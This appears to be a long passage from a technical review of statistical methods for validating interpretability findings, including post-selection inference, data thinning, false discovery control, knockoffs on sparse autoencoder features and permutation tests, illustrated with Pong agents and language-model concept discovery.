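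*Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) describes a method that keeps a concept only if different models agree on how to apply it. One company's language model proposes the concept, models from two other companies apply it independently, and their agreement (*κ*) must be at least 0.70. The paper compares this method with an earlier one that uses a single model throughout. Averaged over ten classification tasks, the two methods predicted the labels equally well. But when two different models applied the earlier method's concepts, *κ* averaged about 0.20, and none of the concepts reached 0.70.

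The new method's average was 0.97, but this overstates how well it did, because many of its concepts are text-matching rules that a computer applies identically every time. Agreement between people is a better test. On two of the tasks, volunteers applied each definition to 25 texts, and their agreement averaged 0.69 and 0.68 for the new concepts, compared with 0.27 and 0.45 for the old ones.

Two language models can also share a misreading, since they learn from much of the same text. For five concepts that required some judgment, Wang and colleagues found an average *κ* of 0.75 between the models but only 0.39 between people. Five concepts aren't many, but the gap is large enough to justify including some human raters. Wang and colleagues also used a single split for each task and didn't measure how much the list of concepts would change if they reran the discovery process.

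### Concepts that restate the reward

A concept can pass tests on new episodes, corrections for multiple tests and review by raters without helping to explain how the agent wins points. In Pong, for example, "the ball has gone past the opponent's paddle" is almost perfectly linked with reward. It would pass all these checks, however many episodes or raters were added, but it only restates the scoring rule. A selector that knows the reward rule is especially likely to propose true positives like this one that don't explain the agent's play, even though knowing the rule doesn't raise the false positive rate.

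Movva and colleagues noticed concepts that restate the outcome among those HypoGeniC produced for restaurant reviews. One, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", explained 67% of the variation in ratings by itself. Restaurant reviews were also the only real dataset on which another method's concepts predicted the outcome better than those of HypotheSAEs, which had found more specific complaints, such as food poisoning and dishonest business practices. Judging concepts by predictive power alone therefore favours those that restate the outcome.

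Wang and colleagues found an even clearer case in recognising sports news, where the earlier method proposed the concept "mention of athlete or sports team", which had a 0.94 correlation with the label. This concept alone achieved 97.2% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the method's full list.

Their own method discourages restatements in two ways. It shows the language model pairs of similar texts with opposite labels, so the model has to look for a specific difference. It also accepts a concept only if it improves on the predictions of those already accepted. In their experiments, no accepted concept correlated with the label above 0.59. In all ten tasks, human raters judged the concepts to be less like the label than the earlier method's concepts.

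The method also allows an explicit limit on the correlation, although Wang and colleagues switched it off for these experiments. In Pong, such a limit could make an explanation worse by excluding whether the paddle is level with the ball as it arrives, which ought to correlate strongly with returning it. A better safeguard in a game is to measure each concept well before the point is decided. "The ball has gone past the opponent's paddle" would then lose most of its predictive power, while a concept that describes good positioning would keep some.

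Fresh data also can't remove a confounder, a third factor that produces a link between a concept and an outcome. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) give the example that talking about national parks helps to predict a politician's party, but only because public land is unevenly distributed among the states. They modify HypotheSAEs to look for differences within groups that the researcher specifies, such as speeches on the same policy area, so the researcher has to think of the confounder first. In a simulation where the relevant topics were scarce, their best version scored 0.73 out of 1 for similarity to the correct concepts, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary lasso.

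HypotheSAEs' results include a likely example. Speeches containing the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" were 30 percentage points more likely to come from a Republican. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2005–07, and the majority party does much of the procedural work. More speeches from the same two years would only confirm the link. Speeches from a Congress with a Democratic majority could show whether the phrase is linked to being a Republican or to belonging to the majority party.

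## What can be done when the same data must serve twice?

Fresh data aren't always available. The 2005–07 Congress is over, a deleted agent can't play new games, and splitting six training runs leaves too few in each part. The analyst then has to choose concepts and test them on the same data. Statisticians have developed several valid ways to do this. They differ in how much the analyst needs to know about the selector, which matters a great deal if the selector is a language model.

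### Testing a concept given that the selector chose it

Suppose an analyst computes a z-score for each Pong concept by dividing its estimated link with the final score by the standard error of that estimate. For a null concept, the z-score follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst reports a concept only if its z-score exceeds 1.96, and one concept has a z-score of 2.2.

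A null concept scores 2.2 or more about 1.4% of the time, so the naive one-sided p-value is 0.014. But nobody would have heard of this concept if it had scored below 1.96. Conditional inference therefore compares it only with null concepts that also passed the cutoff:

Pr(*Z* ≥ 2.2 | *Z* > 1.96) = 0.0139 / 0.0250 ≈ 0.56.

More than half of the null concepts that pass do at least this well, so the score is no evidence of a real link. A reported concept would need a z-score above about 3.02 to get a conditional p-value below 0.05.

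The confidence interval changes even more. The ordinary 95% interval for the true effect runs from 0.24 to 4.16 standard errors, while the conditional one runs from about −13.2 to 3.7. The lower end is so far down because a concept with a strongly negative effect would almost never pass the cutoff, but if it did, it would only just pass, as this one did. The correction is much milder for concepts that score well above the cutoff. For a concept that scores 4, the conditional interval runs from 1.65 to 5.96, close to the ordinary one of 2.04 to 5.96.

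If the selector keeps only the top-ranked concept, the runner-up's score replaces 1.96. If the winner scores 3.0 and the runner-up is uncorrelated with it, the conditional p-value is 0.06 when the runner-up scores 2.0 and 0.72 when it scores 2.9.

All this depends on knowing the cutoff. If a language model had picked the concept after reading the games, nobody could say which scores would have led it to pick a different concept.

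### When the selector is a lasso

The lasso, which HypotheSAEs uses to pick features, has no single cutoff, because whether it keeps one concept depends on the others. But Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference, with Application to the Lasso*, proved that its choice still comes down to a set of linear inequalities. Let *y* be the list of outcomes, such as the final scores of 200 episodes. The lasso selects a particular set of concepts, with particular signs for their coefficients, exactly when

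*Ay* ≤ *b*,

where *A* and *b* depend on the concept values and the penalty *λ*, but not on the outcomes. Some of the inequalities keep each selected concept's coefficient on its side of zero. The others keep each rejected concept from explaining too much of what the selected ones leave over.

The test of one coefficient then has four steps:

1. Write the coefficient as a weighted sum of the outcomes, *η*·*y*.
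2. Separate *y* into this sum and a remainder that is independent of it, which is possible if the noise is normal.
3. Hold the remainder fixed and find the lowest and highest values, *V*<sup>−</sup> and *V*<sup>+</sup>, that the sum could take without breaking any inequality.
4. Compare the observed sum with a normal distribution cut off at *V*<sup>−</sup> and *V*<sup>+</sup>, known as a truncated normal distribution.

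In the example of the single cutoff, *V*<sup>−</sup> was 1.96 and *V*<sup>+</sup> was infinite.

Lee and colleagues tried the method on a diabetes dataset, where the lasso selected body mass index, blood pressure and two variables labelled S3 and S5. With the ordinary intervals, S3 and all the strong effects appeared significant. After the correction, S3 was no longer significant, while the intervals for the strong effects hardly changed. S3 was also not significant with data splitting, but the intervals were about 1.4 times as wide.

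The method needs normal noise of known or well-estimated size, and a penalty chosen without using the outcomes. HypotheSAEs adjusts *λ* until exactly 20 features remain, so these formulas would need further work to cover it. The calculation can also take very long if it conditions only on which concepts the lasso selected, because it must then check every combination of coefficient signs, and 57 concepts have more than 10<sup>17</sup>. Conditioning on the observed signs as well avoids this, but gives wider intervals when effects are weak.

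### Covering everything the selector could have chosen

The method of Berk and colleagues doesn't require any knowledge of how the selector works. Their intervals have the usual form,

estimate ± *K* × standard error,

but *K* is larger than the usual 1.96. They set it so that in 95% of samples, no coefficient in any regression the selector could have chosen lies more than *K* standard errors from its true value. The coefficients that the selector does choose are among these, so their intervals are safe too. This holds even if the analyst tried several selectors, changed their mind and picked the regression with the most impressive coefficient.

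How much wider the intervals must be depends on how much the concepts overlap. If all 228 are uncorrelated, *K* is about 3.7, about the same as with a Bonferroni correction. Overlap raises *K* because each concept's coefficient then changes with the other concepts in the model. Berk and colleagues prove that for a large number of candidates *p*, *K* can't exceed about 0.866√*p*, and they construct an example where it reaches about 0.636√*p*. For 228 concepts, these figures are about 13 and 9.6. A *K* of 13 would make intervals almost seven times as wide as ordinary ones.

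They could compute *K* itself only for up to about 20 candidates, so an analyst with the Pong bank would have to use an upper bound. A regression on all 228 concepts would fit 200 episodes perfectly and leave nothing for estimating the noise, so the analyst would also need more than 228 episodes or a separate noise estimate.

The analyst can keep the correction smaller by narrowing the options before looking at the scores. If each list has at most five concepts, there are about 25 billion possible coefficients, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them gives a *K* of about 7. The analyst can also drop near-duplicates, as long as they are identified from the concept values alone.

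These intervals work for an opaque language model as long as it chooses concepts from a fixed bank, but not if it can invent any concept. Some description will always fit exactly the games that happened to go well, even if it is just a list of their opening positions. A correction for every conceivable concept would therefore have to assume that even a perfect link with the score could arise by chance, so no link could ever be significant.

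Limiting the model's language makes the correction possible again, but sets a high threshold. If each concept has to consist of ten words from a fixed vocabulary of 1,000, there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible concepts. With a Bonferroni correction for that many, a concept would need a correlation of about 0.7 with the score across 200 episodes to be significant. The rule for deciding whether each concept is present would also have to be independent of the scores.

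### Making the choice less sensitive to luck

A selector whose choice hardly depends on the sample needs hardly any correction. Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, turn this into a rule. They imagine an oracle that knows the selection method and the distribution the data come from, but not the data themselves, and tries to imitate the selector's choice. Roughly speaking, a selector is *η*-stable if, for nearly all samples, its probability of making any particular choice is within a factor of *e*<sup>*η*</sup> of the oracle's. (This *η* has nothing to do with the weights in the lasso test.) The analyst then replaces the error rate α with

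α*e*<sup>−*η*</sup>.

The ordinary interval is valid if *η* is 0, because the selection then doesn't depend on the sample. If *η* is 1, the analyst has to compute a 98.2% interval to get 95% confidence.

Few selectors are stable by nature, so Zrnic and Jordan add random noise to the scores before the selector ranks them. For the best of 228 concepts, their formulas with *η* set to 3 give an interval that extends 3.2 standard errors either side, compared with 3.7 for Bonferroni. The noise has an average size of 2.6 standard errors, which could easily push the best concept far down the ranking. With *η* set to 1, the interval shrinks to 2.6 standard errors either side, but the average size of the noise grows to 7.7, which would hide all but the very strongest links. They also cite a sharper version of Bonferroni for the top-ranked candidate, which gives 3.5 without any noise.

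Their own simulations are more encouraging. With 50 observations and 50 to 200 correlated candidates, their method picked features closer to the best one than data splitting did, with intervals of about the same width. It also doesn't need independent observations, which would help with consecutive frames of a game.

In *Infer-and-widen versus split-and-condition*, however, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that stability, Berk and colleagues' method and Bonferroni all centre the interval on the original estimate. Selection has inflated that estimate, so the interval must be very wide to reach the true value. Methods that hold back information for the test also correct the centre. When Perry and colleagues compared the two approaches on two of Zrnic and Jordan's own examples, using the same noisy selection for both, holding back information gave much narrower intervals.

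The randomness in a language model's answers doesn't make them stable. If the model names a concept 90% of the time for this sample and 0.1% of the time for a typical one, the ratio is 900 and *η* is at least 6.8. Nobody can work out such ratios for every answer the model might give. It is safer for the analyst to add enough noise to a table of links to make it stable, and to show the model only that table. The model's choice is then at least as stable as the table, whatever it does with the numbers.

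### Making two copies of one dataset

Added noise can also produce two independent copies of the data, one for the selector and one for the test. Suppose each episode's score *y* has an unknown mean *μ* and normal noise with a known variance σ². The analyst draws a random number *w* for each episode from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance σ². The selector gets *y* + *w* and the test gets *y* − *w*. Both have mean *μ*, and their covariance is

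Cov(*y* + *w*, *y* − *w*) = Var(*y*) − Var(*w*) = σ² − σ² = 0.

For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence. The selector's copy therefore carries no information about the noise in the test's copy, and the proof that justified data splitting also applies here.

Each copy has twice the original variance, so intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as with all the data, the same as with an even split. The analyst can give more information to either step by selecting on *y* + γ*w* and testing on *y* − *w*/γ. If γ is 2, the test's intervals are 12% wider than with all the data, but the copy used for selection has five times the original variance.

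Every episode appears in both copies, so a rare concept can't vanish from one of them as it can with splitting. The method, called data thinning, also works when the data can't be split. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) extends it to other families of distributions in which adding independent members gives another member, such as the Poisson. If the number of times a player hits the ball follows a Poisson distribution, the analyst can toss a coin for each hit, and the number of heads will be independent of the number of tails. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that sample splitting and thinning follow from the same principle.

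The two copies are independent only if the scores are normally distributed and the analyst knows their variance. If the analyst assumes half the true variance and so adds too little noise, the copies have a correlation of one third, and some of the chance variation that influenced the selection also affects the test. Six training runs are too few to estimate the variance well, so thinning is risky in one of the cases where splitting the data does the most harm. Pong scores are also whole numbers that stop at 21, so they are only roughly normal. The analyst could instead thin an average over many episodes, which is closer to normal.

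A single win or loss can't be thinned, but data fission can handle it. Perry and colleagues describe fission as making two dependent parts, then testing the second in a way that accounts for what the first revealed. For example, the analyst could reverse each rally's result with 20% probability and show the selector only this altered record. If the agent wins half its rallies overall and the concept is null, there is an 80% chance that a rally the selector saw as a win was actually a win.

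Suppose the selector picks "the rally began on an even-numbered frame" because the altered record shows 61 wins in 100 such rallies. The expected number of true wins is then not 50 but

0.8 × 61 + 0.2 × 39 = 56.6,

with a standard deviation of 4. If the true number is also 61, it is only 1.1 standard deviations above what luck predicts. An ordinary test would have given a p-value of 0.035.

Thinning and fission both work with a language model as the selector, because the proof concerns only what the model was given. It is hard to make sure the model received nothing else. Adding noise to the final scores is pointless if the model is also given a description of every rally, or frames with the real score at the top.

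### Reusing what the selector left over

Data splitting discards any evidence left in the selector's half of the data after the choice, but data carving keeps it. In data carving, the selector chooses using one part of the data, and the analyst then tests that choice on all of the data, conditional on the choice having been made.

For example, suppose the selector reports a concept if its z-score in the first half of the data exceeds 1.96, and a concept scores 3.0 in the first half and 1.5 in the second. Splitting, which uses only the second half for the test, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.067. Carving gives about 0.022, the probability that a null concept that passed the cutoff would have a combined score at least this high. The first half adds evidence because 3.0 is well above the cutoff. If the concept had scored only 2.2 in the first half, carving would have given about 0.10, which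 is worse than splitting. Carving does better on average, but unlike splitting, it requires knowing the selector's rule.

### Rerunning a selector nobody can write down

Until recently, a statistician had to derive the inequalities for each new selector by hand. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, August 2026) introduced AutoSI, a tool that derives them from the selector's code. AutoSI changes the data along a line on which only the strength of the tested link varies. It represents every number in the selector's calculation as a ratio of two polynomials in the position on that line. Whenever the code compares two numbers, AutoSI solves for the stretch of the line on which the comparison would have the same result. It repeats this along the line, collects all the stretches that lead to the same selection,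 and computes the p-value from a normal distribution restricted to them.

The result is exact if the noise is normal with a known covariance. AutoSI can handle a lasso whose penalty is chosen by cross-validation, that is, by testing each penalty on parts of the data left out of the fit. No earlier exact method covered the version tested, which involves polynomials of degree 12.

In simulations with 20 candidate features, AutoSI kept the false positive rate at about 5% and detected more real effects than the other valid methods compared. But the main alternative was a Bonferroni correction for all 2<sup>20</sup> possible feature sets, which is easy to beat. Katsuoka and colleagues excluded data splitting from this comparison because it had failed when observations were correlated, although it had worked when they were independent. On 100-row samples from seven real datasets, AutoSI found the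 tested feature significant 30–84% of the time with the cross-validated lasso, compared with 13–68% for Bonferroni.

AutoSI covers any selector that is deterministic, always finishes, uses only ordinary arithmetic and makes all its decisions by comparing numbers. A language model doesn't qualify, because its calculations involve exponentials and it usually picks its words partly at random. DRS probably doesn't qualify in practice either. Its integer programme compares numbers, but its Q-values come from a long series of training updates, and each update would raise the degree of the polynomials.

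The analyst can still learn how an opaque selection procedure behaves by rerunning it on altered data. *Inference after black box selection* (2019) varies the data along a line, much as AutoSI does, but estimates the probability of the same selection at each point instead of deriving it.

Liu, Markovic-Voronov and Taylor (2022), in *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping*, alter the data in a less restricted way:

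1. They create new datasets by drawing observations at random from the original, with replacement, and run the selector on each. Their experiments used about 3,000.
2. They record whether it made the same selection as before, along with a summary of the data, such as the average for each candidate.
3. They train a small neural network to predict the probability of that selection from the summary.
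4. They multiply the usual normal distribution of the estimate by this probability, which gives the distribution of the estimate among samples that lead to the same selection.

Liu and colleagues simulated a clinical trial of 50 useless treatments. The first stage picked the treatment with the best average, and the second stage tested it on new patients, a quarter as many as it had in the first stage. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value far less than 90% of the time. Intervals from the second stage alone had correct coverage but were the longest. Liu and colleagues' method also had correct coverage, and its intervals were shorter because it used data from both stages.

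Their method excludes researchers' subjective choices because a person can't repeat an analysis 3,000 times without remembering the earlier runs. A language model can, and at $1.68 a run for an AI analyst like those in the immigration study, 3,000 runs would cost about $5,000. But the method has some requirements that a language model can easily fail to meet.

The selection has to depend on the data only through the summary. A model that reads 200 complete games may react to anything in them, but the analyst can meet this condition by giving the model only the summary. The probability of the selection also has to change smoothly with the data, and the model has to make the same selection often enough to study. If it names a concept in one run out of 1,000, 3,000 runs will produce about three examples, which isn't enough to estimate how the probability varies. The analyst also has to decide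 whether "the ball is above the paddle" and "the paddle is below the ball" count as the same selection, and apply that rule in every run.

A more serious problem arises if the model has memorized which concept did best in a public dataset. It will then choose that concept no matter how the analyst alters the scores. The choice will seem independent of the data, so the method will make no correction, even though the choice came from the original scores.

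### Letting the data overrule the language model

The methods so far treat the selector's list as final and adjust the tests. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces BC-LLM, which instead treats the list as uncertain. It produces many lists and uses the share that contain a concept as the probability that the concept belongs in the model. This is a Bayesian posterior probability, which combines what seemed plausible beforehand with how well each list fits the data.

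BC-LLM starts with a list of *K* concepts and revises them one at a time:

1. It drops one concept and picks a random half of the data.
2. It summarises which words and phrases in that half help to predict the outcome, beyond what the remaining concepts already explain.
3. A language model reads the summary and proposes about ten replacements, phrased as yes-or-no questions, then answers them for every text or image.
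4. BC-LLM favours the proposals that best predict the other half of the data, picks one, and decides whether to accept it.

In the version with a single proposal, the probability of accepting it is the smaller of 1 and

Pr(other half's outcomes | new list, first half) / Pr(other half's outcomes | old list, first half).

A new list always replaces the old one if it makes the other half's outcomes more likely. If it makes them half as likely, it still replaces the old one half the time, so the process keeps exploring.

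Splitting the data at each step leaves some data that can be used to reject the language model's proposals. Feng and colleagues considered showing the model all the data and treating its proposals as if they already reflected all the evidence. The formula would then accept every proposal, because no data would remain to test it. They also considered showing the model no data, which is valid but wasteful because the model would propose many irrelevant concepts.

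In one experiment, the outcome was invented and depended on five facts in real clinical notes, such as whether the patient smoked or was unemployed. The language model was given no description of the outcome. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five correct concepts, and it found more of those concepts than other methods did. Its results also left uncertainty between near-identical versions of the smoking concept, as they should when the data can't distinguish them.

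The results on real outcomes were less clear. Across 37 tasks of telling related bird species apart, BC-LLM averaged 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for concepts that people had chosen and labelled, and 66.4% for an ordinary image network. The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Adding BC-LLM's concepts to an existing model that predicts which heart failure patients will return to hospital raised its score from 0.60 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing, but the confidence interval for the new score runs from 0.58 to 0.70. Four clinicians rated BC-LLM's concepts 2.5 out of 3 for relevance on average, and those from other methods 2.1 or lower.

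A posterior probability can protect against trusting a concept from a large bank that fits well only by chance. Suppose all 228 concepts are independent, null and equally plausible beforehand, and the list has room for one. The best-fitting concept typically has a naive p-value of 0.003, but its posterior probability is only about 13%, because so many others fit almost as well. But this probability compares the concepts with each other, not with the possibility that none of them matters. BC-LLM always fills all *K* places, so if the language model proposed only three null concepts for one place, at least one would get a probability of a third or more.

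Feng and colleagues prove that as the amount of data grows without limit, BC-LLM puts almost all its probability on the list that predicts best. This holds even if the language model's beliefs are inaccurate or inconsistent. The theorem requires independent observations and one best list that is clearly better than all others. Two phrasings of the same concept violate the second condition, and Pong's overlapping concepts would come close to violating it. The language model must also have at least some fixed chance, whatever the data, of proposing a missing concept that would most improve the list. Because the theorem concerns unlimited data, it gives no error rate for 200 episodes.

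It also describes the lists that BC-LLM would produce if it ran for long enough. Such Bayesian methods typically generate thousands of samples, but a language model has to read every text again for each new set of proposals. Feng and colleagues therefore went through the list about five times and kept roughly the last 20 versions. In the hospital study, "history of drug use" had a probability of 0.76 and "substance dependence" 0.06. All the published probabilities match a whole number of lists out of 17, which would mean that the first concept appeared in 13 lists and the second in 1. Even 17 independent lists would leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on the first figure, and these weren't independent, because each differed from the one before by at most one concept.

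## How are false discoveries limited among thousands of features?

A language model's SAE features can outnumber the Pong bank by more than a hundred to one. With 32,768 features, a Bonferroni correction at the 10% level accepts only p-values below about 0.000003, because it is designed to prevent even one false positive. Researchers looking for features to investigate can usually tolerate a few false positives if they know roughly how many to expect.

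### Accepting a known share of errors

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false. If a procedure reports *R* features and *V* of them are null, then

FDR = expected value of *V* / max(*R*, 1),

where the maximum only avoids dividing by zero when the procedure reports nothing.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard way of controlling this rate in 1995. The analyst picks a target, such as 10%, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value has a limit, which is its rank times the target, divided by the number of features. The analyst finds the last p-value within its limit, then selects that feature and all those ranked above it. Here is an invented example with ten features:

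| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.10 | No |

The procedure selects five features, including the fourth, which missed its own limit. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would select two.

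Suppose the analyst accepts every p-value up to 0.047. If all ten features were null, 0.47 of them would pass on average. Five passed, so the estimated share of false discoveries among them is 0.47/5, or 9.4%. Accepting the sixth feature as well would raise the estimate to 0.9/6, or 15%. The cutoff therefore rises with the number of features that pass. If 1,000 of the 32,768 SAE features pass, the cutoff is about 0.003, a thousand times Bonferroni's.

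The 10% is an average over repeated samples, so a particular list can be much worse. For example, if every concept is null in the Pong bank made of 12 groups of 19 identical concepts, the procedure selects nothing in nine samples out of ten, but makes at least 19 false discoveries in the other one.

The guarantee also applies only to the full list of selected features. If an analyst selects 100 features and writes about the three most surprising, the 10% limit on false discoveries doesn't apply to those three, since a false finding may well be surprising because it is false.

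As with a Bonferroni correction, the number of tests has to include the candidates that were discarded. Suppose a selector starts with 228 independent null concepts and keeps the 57 with the smallest p-values, and the analyst applies the procedure only to those 57, using the same data. Each limit is then four times too high, and the chance of reporting at least one false discovery is about 40% instead of 10%.

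Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, points out that the original procedure assumes p-values are independent or have a particular kind of positive dependence, which may not hold for SAE features because they can overlap. A version that is valid under any form of dependence has p-value limits about six times stricter for 228 concepts and 11 times stricter for 32,768.

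### Letting each feature compete with a decoy

Analysts usually apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to features one at a time. If one feature responds to the word "terrible" and another to negative adjectives in general, both will be linked to bad reviews. Knockoffs test a narrower claim, that a feature helps to predict the label even when all the other features are known. They don't need p-values. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to SAE features in four steps:

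1. Build a decoy, called a knockoff, for each feature. The decoys should be so similar to the originals that swapping any feature with its decoy leaves the joint distribution of all the features and decoys unchanged. The analyst builds them without using the labels, so they add nothing to what the originals reveal about the label.
2. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the originals and decoys together. Enkhbayar used a logistic regression with a lasso penalty.
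3. Score each feature by *W* = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the decoy|. A positive score means that the original won.
4. Choose the smallest threshold *t* for which

(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 10%,

and select the features with *W* ≥ *t*.

A null feature is equally likely to beat its decoy or lose to it, so the number of decoys that win by at least *t* estimates the number of null features that win by at least *t*, which are the false discoveries. Adding 1 to this count makes the estimate cautious. With the added 1, a 10% target means the method selects either at least ten features or none, so it would miss a behaviour that depends on only five.

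Enkhbayar used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and an SAE with 32,768 features. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. This selection didn't use the labels, so it doesn't raise the error rate. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. Under the formula, at most 11 decoys can have won by that margin.

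### What the 129 features have passed

Enkhbayar calls the 129 features "genuine" and says that researchers can report that at most 10% of them are false. The second statement is too strong, because the false discovery rate is an average. The list also depends on one random draw of decoys and could change with another.

The guarantee may not hold even on average here. Enkhbayar writes in the introduction that it doesn't require normality, but the decoys come from a normal distribution fitted to the features' averages and covariances. One of the top ten features is active in about 5% of sentences and zero in the rest, whereas a normally distributed decoy is hardly ever exactly zero and is often negative. This makes the feature and its decoy easy to tell apart, so an irrelevant feature may not have an equal chance of scoring above or below its decoy, as the guarantee requires. Running the method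 on shuffled labels would be an easy way to look for this problem.

Some of the 383 unselected features probably have real links, although Enkhbayar describes them as noise or spurious correlations. A feature can fail because its link is weak or because another feature carries the same information. If all 383 were null, originals and decoys would have won about equally often. The originals won 203 times and the decoys at most 180, and the average score was slightly above zero even though the selection had removed the highest scores.

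A decoy has no information of its own about the label, so when it beats a real feature, the most likely reason is luck. Step 4 counts these wins to estimate how often luck produces a win. The five features with the most negative scores therefore probably lost to their decoys by chance, although Enkhbayar calls them "actively misleading".

As further support, Enkhbayar reports that the selected features score 5.4 times as high as the typical size of the other scores, with a standardised difference (Cohen's *d*) of 1.79. Neither figure tests whether the features are real, because sorting any set of numbers and cutting it in two produces a gap. If the 512 scores were pure noise from a normal distribution, the top 129 would have a ratio of about 2 and a *d* of about 2.7, so the reported ratio is higher than this sort of noise would give, but the reported *d* is lower.

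The most important limit is that the labels record whether people found a sentence positive, not anything that Pythia-70M did. The result is therefore evidence of a link with the label, not of an action link. The link is also conditional on only the other 511 candidates, so a selected feature may be a proxy for one of the 32,256 features that Enkhbayar left out. Enkhbayar acknowledges that an association with the label doesn't establish causal importance, though the word "genuine" rather obscures this.

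Pong would be a hard case for this version of the method, because an analyst with 200 episodes would have fewer observations than the 228 concepts. Overlap between concepts adds to the difficulty. The most redundant combination of features limits how far every decoy may differ from its original. If two concepts always had the same value, every decoy would be nearly a copy of its original, and real concepts would score higher than their decoys only slightly more often than null concepts would.

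### Discoveries in survey answers

Carlson's framework is for social scientists who have a pile of texts and no list of concepts in mind. It has four parts:

- **A concept dictionary.** Carlson runs each text through Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, and a public SAE trained on its activations. Each feature gets a 1 if it is active anywhere in the text and a 0 otherwise.
- **A test statistic for each feature,** such as the difference in how often it appears in two groups of texts.
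- **Selective inference.** The analyst chooses a number *k* and keeps the probability of *k* or more false discoveries below 5%. With *k* = 1, this is the same aim as Bonferroni's.
- **Generated descriptions.** A language model reads the passages that activate a selected feature most and describes it in a phrase.

The third part finds its cutoff by simulation. Carlson subtracts each feature's average so that no real effect remains, then gives every text a random weight, recomputes all the statistics and records the *k*-th largest. The cutoff is the value exceeded in only 5% of 10,000 repetitions. Overlapping features share the same weights, so their statistics rise and fall together, as in the real data. This makes the cutoff less strict than one that allows for the worst possible dependence. The theory behind this method holds for large samples and small *k*.

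The main application reanalyses an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues on political dissent. Participants saw a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. The two versions differed in whether the person had read an article supporting the campaign before or after joining. One version was meant to give "social cover", an acceptable reason for an unpopular position. Participants then explained in their own words why they thought the person had joined.

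There were 1,033 answers and 12,005 usable features. With *k* = 1, Carlson made two discoveries, both about articles, which social cover made about 13 percentage points more common. With *k* = 5, there were 11 discoveries, including mentions of a prestigious author or institution, which rose by 7 points, and words such as "might" that express uncertainty, which fell by 13 points.

With 95% confidence, no more than four of the 11 discoveries on the longer list are false. More than a third could therefore be false, so this guarantee differs from a 10% false discovery rate and is weaker for a list this short. Carlson reports both lists, so readers can see what the more lenient standard added. Several of the 11 are near-repetitions, such as "mentions of an article" and "article or report content".

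The guarantee covers the features, not their descriptions. The public catalogue for this SAE describes the first two discoveries as references to articles or news reports. Carlson's own descriptions are based on the survey answers, and they describe one of the two as articles linking police defunding to increased violent crime. The statistics are the same under either description, but the second is a much more specific claim. HypotheSAEs avoids this problem by testing the named concept itself.

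A second application produced 818 discoveries from 503 answers to the question of what causes high inflation. The large number means little because the null hypothesis was that a feature never appears in such answers, and a single appearance disproves that. All 3,915 features in the test had appeared at least once. The confidence intervals are more useful. For example, terms related to monetary policy appear in 22–36% of answers.

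### Shuffling the rewards

Cutoffs and decoys both require assumptions about how the features behave. An analyst can avoid most of these assumptions by running the entire selection on data made to contain nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the general form of this test, and shuffling the labels is one case of it.

For Pong, the analyst first runs the selector on the real data and notes the correlation between its best concept and the final score. The analyst then shuffles the scores among the 200 episodes, runs the selector again from the beginning, and notes the correlation of whichever concept now comes out best. After *B* such shuffles,

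*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that did at least as well as the real data) / (*B* + 1).

Suppose the best of the 228 concepts has a correlation of 0.24, with an ordinary p-value of about 0.0006. If the concepts are independent, about 130 of 999 shuffles will produce a best concept at least as strong, so the corrected p-value is 131/1,000, or 0.13. If the bank consists of 12 groups of identical concepts, only about seven shuffles will, so the corrected p-value is 0.008. The analyst doesn't need to know how much the concepts overlap, because the shuffled data have the same overlap.

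The test also adjusts to the information the selector had. It becomes an ordinary test of one concept when the selector has only the reward rule, and requires stronger evidence when the selector follows the rewards.

The number of shuffles, *B*, can be small because the error rate is correct for any *B*. However, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 shuffles and 0.0099 for 100. Rerunning a language model selector 20 times is practical.

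It matters more that the rerun includes every step that used the rewards. If the analyst shuffled the scores only after the selector had chosen its concept, the result would again be the naive 0.0006. For DRS, the analyst would have to retrain the Q-network on each shuffled recording, and the recorded moves would still come from an agent that had learned from the real rewards. As with splitting, the analyst should shuffle whole episodes, not frames, and the test can't correct for a language model that has memorised the dataset.

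### Networks that have learned nothing

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* comes from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests.

The equivalent for AI is to run an interpretability method on a network with random weights. The paper does this with BERT, an older language model. Some of the randomised BERT's activations on 300 film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, at p-values below 0.05. A correction for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations.

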